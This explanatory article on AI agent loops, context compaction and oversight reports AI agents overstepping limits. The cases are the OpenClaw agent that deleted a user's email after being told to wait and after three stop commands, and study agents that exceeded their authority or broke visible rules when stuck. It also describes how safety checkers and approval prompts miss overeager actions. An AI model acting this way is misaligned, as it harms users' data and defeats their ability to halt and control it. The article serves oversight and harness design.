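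The model had learned to avoid loops, but it often did so by stopping. The training data may have encouraged this, because the first different action after a loop is sometimes a final answer, and DeLoop marks it as the better choice without checking whether it is correct. Giving up after five steps instead of 15 uses fewer tokens, but the user still doesn't get a solution.

Across the methods that Chen and colleagues tried on Qwen3-8B, loop rate is a poor guide to success.

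| Method on CodeGym | Loop rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard summaries | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 46.7% | 23.7% |
| ACON | 46.3% | 29.3% |
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| DeLoop with pairs from other tasks | 10.1% | 30.3% |

ACON and LLMLingua-2 had almost the same loop rate but differed by 5.6 points in success rate. ACON also solved more tasks than DeLoop, even though it looped more than seven times as often. Several rows come from one run of 300 tasks, so gaps of a few points may be chance. Still, what a summary keeps can affect success in ways unrelated to looping.

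The last row adds 4,635 pairs from household, terminal and other tasks. This version did better on CodeGym and raised success with full history from 31.7% to 36.2%. On other benchmarks, the loop rate again fell without a clear gain in success. On AppWorld, loops fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but success slipped from 7.0% to 5.8%. On ScienceWorld, loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, and success from 3.5% to 1.5%. The original model could hardly do either set of tasks, so the drops in success may be chance, but it also had little underlying ability for loop training to bring out. On the web-research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, the loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% with no change in accuracy.

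Frontier models may gain more from each loop they avoid, as the larger Qwen models did, but they loop less often. The training also requires access to a model's weights.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

No method here works for every kind of repetition, and several make another kind worse. The table lists the best-supported remedy for each cause.

| Cause | Remedy to try first | When it fails |
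|---|---|---|
| Old tool output crowds the context | Hide results after a set number of turns | The agent can't fetch an exact value again |
| A summary leaves out finished work | Better summary instructions, a short progress note, and stored originals | The note or summary is wrong |
| The model keeps following its early misreading of a request | Restart from the user's messages | Needed facts exist only in tool results |
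| A mistake is already in the files | An independent check, then a fresh context | Nobody can check the result cheaply |
| The model repeats calls it can still see | Training on its own loops | It stops early instead of finding another approach |
| The model lacks a fact or skill | A stronger model or a person | Cleaning the context supplies neither |

A log of identical calls fits more than one of these rows. A developer can narrow them down by restoring the record of the earlier call and resampling the next action several times. If the repeats mostly stop, the harness had removed something the agent needed. If they continue, a larger memory is unlikely to help, and the developer can then check whether the agent is missing a step that would change the result, as it was in the server search.

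## What this means for oversight: lost instructions and unwatched runs

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest messages to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to," but it began deleting messages. A loop mostly wastes time and money, but an agent that loses an instruction like this one can do what its user ruled out.

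### What happened in the inbox

The agent ran on a Mac mini, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes the accompanying screenshot. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes there.

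Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in Fortune's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue blamed compaction. The workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believed the agent lost her instruction then. The news reports rely on her account and don't include the summary the agent worked from, so her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. She also told a commenter about another possible cause, which was that she might have missed something when she earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find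 in the agent's files.

Losing the original instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The harness may have been at fault. OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, whose number suggests it was released the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run, according to its release notes. Earlier versions may have passed both to the model as ordinary messages.

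The weeks of successful testing gave little protection because the test inbox never filled the context enough to trigger compaction. A developer can test for this problem by lowering the compaction threshold until the test task crosses it several times.

### Re-creating the incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent nearly the same request in a simulated mailbox of 460 messages, or about 157,000 tokens. The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with tools to list, read and delete messages. A script played the user and told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

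The researchers ran the agent up to its first compaction 20 times. They then continued each run five times, each time with a different phrase, such as "Continue" or "Go on", for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it made deletions afterwards in 30 sessions. In one of those 30, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam messages, and the agent deleted ten.

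In 25 sessions, the agent worked from a summary that kept the instruction to wait. It deleted messages in 2 of these (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). This supports Yue's explanation, but the 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 100 independent sessions. The zero deletion rate before compaction comes from only 20 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The rates before and after compaction also describe different stages of the task, and an agent may be more likely to start deleting once it has finished choosing candidates.

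A second comparison avoids that problem. It started from the same summaries and mailboxes, but the script repeated the instruction to wait in its first message after compaction. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote a statement that resembled approval and then deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

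### How often summaries drop a user's limits

Yue's instruction is a side constraint, a user's standing limit on how a task may be done. An agent can finish the task without it, so a summary written to keep the task moving may leave it out.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by writing 15 side constraints, such as showing the user every message before sending it. They added one at a time to the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens, then compacted the histories with several methods. On average, the methods kept 17% of the constraints. Keeping only the latest five turns preserved almost none, because it discards all older text. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on 220,000-token histories, kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of history and the summary prompt.

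Summaries of long histories are barely longer than summaries of short ones. When gpt-oss-120b summarized tool-use histories using the summary prompt from the coding agent Pi, it wrote an average of 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one. The summary of the longer history therefore has to cover ten times as much material in nearly the same space, which leaves less room for an early constraint. With this setup, the share of constraints that survived summarization fell from 59% at 50,000 tokens to 36% at 100,000.

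Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive compaction. In the same setup, constraints in the last message before compaction survived about 80% of the time. Labelling a constraint as important raised its survival from 24% to 38% when the user hadn't said how long it applied. In a separate test on chat histories, repeating the constraint helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repeats.

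The chat histories made the test unusually hard because they joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a model might reasonably have treated a request from the first one as out of date. But retention was also low on research histories that came from a single continuous run. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

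Losing a constraint doesn't always lead to a violation. The researchers asked a model to choose between a permitted and a forbidden action for these GitHub constraints. After compaction, it chose correctly 80% to 86% of the time, and restating the constraint raised this to between 93% and 98%. The model would probably have followed many of the constraints without being told to.

### The model that writes the summary

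In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what agents do when a request conflicts with an earlier rule. In each of nine simulated tasks, an agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some other work, and then received a request that the rule forbade. Chen ran the tasks on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

No model broke a rule while the rule was in the full context. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When models never received the rule, they broke it in 47% of runs.

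The increase was 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, and 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models probably learned the general norms in training, so they don't need them in the context. An agent that reliably refuses obviously dangerous requests may still forget a particular user's instructions.

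Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the share of runs that broke a rule, out of 15 for each pairing.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| Average | 55% | 38% | 29% | |

The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent in these tests, though both clearly mattered. The averages differ by 51 points between summarisers and 26 points between agents. GLM looked safe when it read its own summaries but broke the rule in more than half of runs when it read DeepSeek's. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries therefore needs to test the agent again.

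Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It increased them by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool.

These rates depend on how much the harness compresses the history. When Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few people would set a 15-word limit for a long task, but harnesses compact a long run's history more than once, and in another test violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

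### When a visible rule is enough

If the missing rule causes the violations, putting it back should prevent them. Chen tested this with constraint pinning, in which the harness stores the rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *The Missing Boundary*, which tested five models, four of them not tested by Chen, on simulated office and technical work. In one task, an agent could prepare to roll back a production system but needed the release owner's approval to go ahead. Across four such tasks, agents overstepped their authority in 87 of 100 runs when they had a summary that left out the limits. They never did so in 100 runs with the full history or in 100 runs with a summary that kept the limits.

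The researchers removed those limits on purpose, so the 87% shows what can happen after a limit disappears, but not how often summaries omit a limit. They also chose four tasks in which violations were common. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the violation rate was 62%.

An earlier experiment in the same study was less reassuring. Even with all the limits in view, agents violated them in 28 of 300 runs (9.3%) when a forbidden action was available. The published totals show that all 28 came from one of the six tasks, in which an agent trying to recover a research file could contact an outside service without permission. That task produced 78 violations across all conditions. At most 50 could have come from runs with the limits missing, and none came from runs in which the forbidden action was unavailable. At least 28 must have occurred with the limits in view, and 28 is the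 total for that condition across all six tasks.

Agents broke a visible limit in 28 of 50 runs on this task, but in none of the 500 comparable runs on the other 15 tasks. Ying and colleagues label the problem "path exhaustion", which suggests that the agents broke the limit after their permitted options had failed. A stuck agent may be more likely to break a rule it can still read.

The simulated inbox also had violations after the script restated the limit. Several differences from Chen's tests may explain this:

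- Chen's agents had one decision to make soon after the rule reappeared. The inbox agent kept working, possibly for many steps, and could delete something at any of them. A 0.3% chance per step adds up to 14% over 50 steps.
- "Don't act until I tell you to" stops applying once the user gives permission, and a model could mistake "keep going" for permission. Nothing in Chen's test of external email could be misread in that way.
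- The inbox agent's summary could still describe deletion as the task, so the reminder and the summary might contradict each other.
- Only the inbox test used gpt-oss-120b, which may follow such limits less reliably than other models.

Goal drift in the trading simulation happened without any compaction, so keeping the user's limits in view removes only one cause of disobedience.

### Keeping limits out of the summary

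Pinning requires the harness to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for this. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds to a list any instruction that would still apply if the user later asked about something unrelated. After compaction, the harness attaches the list to the summary.

The list retained between 90% and 95% of the injected constraints, depending on the kind of history. On two-choice questions about what to do next, attaching the list raised compliance from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. The model reads only the user's messages, so it took at most 13 seconds per 100,000-token history. Asking the summariser itself to preserve constraints worked less well, retaining less than 40% of them on the chat histories.

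A list like this can also keep a constraint for too long, because the update step adds new constraints and skips duplicates but doesn't remove those the user has withdrawn. If Yue had reviewed the suggestions and told the agent to go ahead, her instruction to wait would have stayed on the list, and the agent might have refused to continue. Users should therefore be able to see and edit the list.

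Chen looked for a similar drawback and found none. Agents completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed when the rules were pinned, compared with 90% when the rules were in the context but not pinned. A pinned rule took about 47 tokens.

OpenClaw offers a manual version. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of the project's maintainers, advises users to put lasting rules in files instead of the chat, because the files survive compaction. *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, a change to OpenClaw's code, includes an example configuration that puts two sections of such a file, one called "Red Lines", back into the context after compaction. OpenClaw Playbook describes another option, in which the harness reminds the agent to save important notes before compaction. This option depends on the agent recognising that a passing remark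 is a rule.

### Activity, progress and caps

A person who checks on a long run often sees a stream of commands, which shows that the agent is active but not that it is making progress. Agents stuck in loops also produce a stream of commands, as did Yue's agent while it was deleting her mail. A high step count can mean that the task is difficult, that the agent is wasting work, or that it is doing damage quickly.

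Measuring progress from the task itself is better. In early trials, Wang and colleagues found that their agent sometimes treated the whole inbox as covered when it wasn't, so they had their script report how many messages the agent had not yet listed. An agent that lists 25 messages at a time needs 19 calls to cover 460. If it has made 40 calls and seen only 200 different messages, which should take 8 calls, at least 32 of the calls were unnecessary. This kind of measure is easy to define for an inbox but hard for open-ended research, where reading a tenth source may or may not help.

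When a harness can't measure progress, it can still limit the resources a run uses.

| Cap | What it limits well | What it can miss | What it may cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Repeated calls by one agent | A single command that deletes everything | A long task that is nearly finished |
| Time | Tools that hang and slow retries | Damage done in the first minute | A slow but necessary test |
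| Spending | Long contexts and large teams of agents | Cheap but destructive commands | Costly work that is going well |

A spending cap is the most direct protection against the runaway bills that unbounded code can produce. None of the three would have helped Yue much, because her agent's commands were few, fast and cheap. A limit on effects, such as ten deleted messages per run, would have suited her case better, but someone would have to decide in advance which effects matter.

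Caps also stop useful work. In Chung and colleagues' tests of web agents, when Claude 3.7 hit the step limit, it was about twice as likely to be making slow progress as to be looping, while for o4-mini the proportions were roughly reversed. The same cap can therefore mostly interrupt progress in one model and mostly end loops in another. A stuck agent may also recover late, as Gemini did when it escaped the sloping road in *Pokémon* after four hours.

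A harness can reduce this loss by pausing at the cap instead of ending the run. It saves the files and history, reports what has changed since the last check, and prompts someone to decide whether to continue. If the run pauses overnight and nobody is awake to respond, it still sits idle until morning.

### Approvals that don't depend on memory

An instruction to ask first works only if it stays in the model's context and the model follows it. An approval gate is code in the harness that holds an action until someone accepts it. Compaction can't remove the gate because it isn't part of the context. In Wang and colleagues' simulated mailbox, the deletion tool had no gate. The script never gave approval, so a gate would have prevented all the deletions, regardless of what the summary contained.

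The gate has to cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent deleted mail by running terminal commands, so a gate on a separate email tool wouldn't have stopped it. Giving an agent read-only access to the mailbox is simpler and safer, but then the user has to delete the mail.

Approvals take up people's time and attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be harmless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports stronger evidence from a controlled study by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session with one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. People may be more careful with their own files than with a test project, but the result is evidence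 against relying on frequent prompts.

One remedy is to require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public API are irreversible. At that rate, a 500-call run would stop for approval four times on average. The estimate is based on Claude's reading of individual calls. Some tasks, such as sending invoices, would require approval far more often.

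Another is to have a model review actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions such as reading files run automatically, and a separate model checks riskier ones first. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
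|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column covers 10,000 real tool calls. The second covers only 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the 17% amounts to about nine misses. According to Anthropic, the checker usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise overwriting its shared history. In the controlled study, auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

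A single false alarm does little harm, because the agent is told why its action was refused and can try something else. But at a rate of 0.4% per action, a 200-action run has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the process, which can cut an overnight run short, as a step cap can.

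A model that checks the agent also needs the user's original words. If it reads the same compacted history as the agent, the limit it is supposed to enforce may be missing from that history.

### How closely people watch

Goldman's report describes early users who check logs and review outputs while their agents run for hours. Breeanna Whitehead, who runs a consultancy that builds such systems, told Goldman that people tend to either trust agents too much or check every output. Whitehead recommends deciding in advance which work to delegate fully, which to review quickly and which to keep for people.

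In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

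The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". Some of these were probably loops, but the category also covers slow tools and overlong work, so we can't calculate a loop rate from it. Claude classified the reasons itself, and the researchers couldn't read the sessions because of privacy restrictions.

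People also interrupt only the runs they are watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 45 minutes, so these figures mostly describe short exchanges with a person nearby. Anthropic estimates that on its public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

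Agents can also stop and ask for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent detects that something is unclear, but an agent that has lost an instruction has no reason to ask about it.

### Keeping the full log, and reading it

Yue's case remains uncertain partly because outsiders cannot compare the agent's context before and after compaction. A complete log would show what the agent could see. It should include every user message, tool call, result and approval, the text of each summary, and enough information to reconstruct what the model read before each action. An investigator could then restore the missing instruction and rerun the next step several times, as Wang and colleagues did with their reminder.

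Storing this doesn't have to take much space. The agent in the earlier re-reading example produces about 343,000 tokens in 200 steps. Saving the whole prompt at every step would mean storing about 34 million tokens, but the harness can save each item once and record which items each prompt contained. Privacy is a bigger problem. A full log of an email agent contains much of the user's email, including messages that the user later deletes.

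Reading the log is harder than keeping it, since a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 17 hours to get through those 343,000 tokens. Even on shorter benchmark runs, people labeling failures often disagree about what went wrong.

Models read faster, but giving them more of the record doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's auto-mode checker became worse at catching overeager actions when it could also see the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier for the checker to read and makes the agent's account less likely to influence the verdict. The assistant's earlier messages similarly misled AC3's analyser. In these tests, models judged single actions and short conversations, so the results don't show how well a model can review a whole night's work.

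A reviewer can start with the actions that changed something, such as deleted files, sent messages and altered settings, and compare them with the user's original request. This takes far less time than reading everything, but it can miss a run that changed nothing because it was stuck in a loop all night. Counting repeated calls would reveal many of these runs.

When something has gone wrong, the reviewer should read backwards from the first visible sign of trouble. In the failed terminal runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came well before that sign. A reviewer who read forwards from the first error message would see the agent's failed repairs but miss the mistake that made them necessary.
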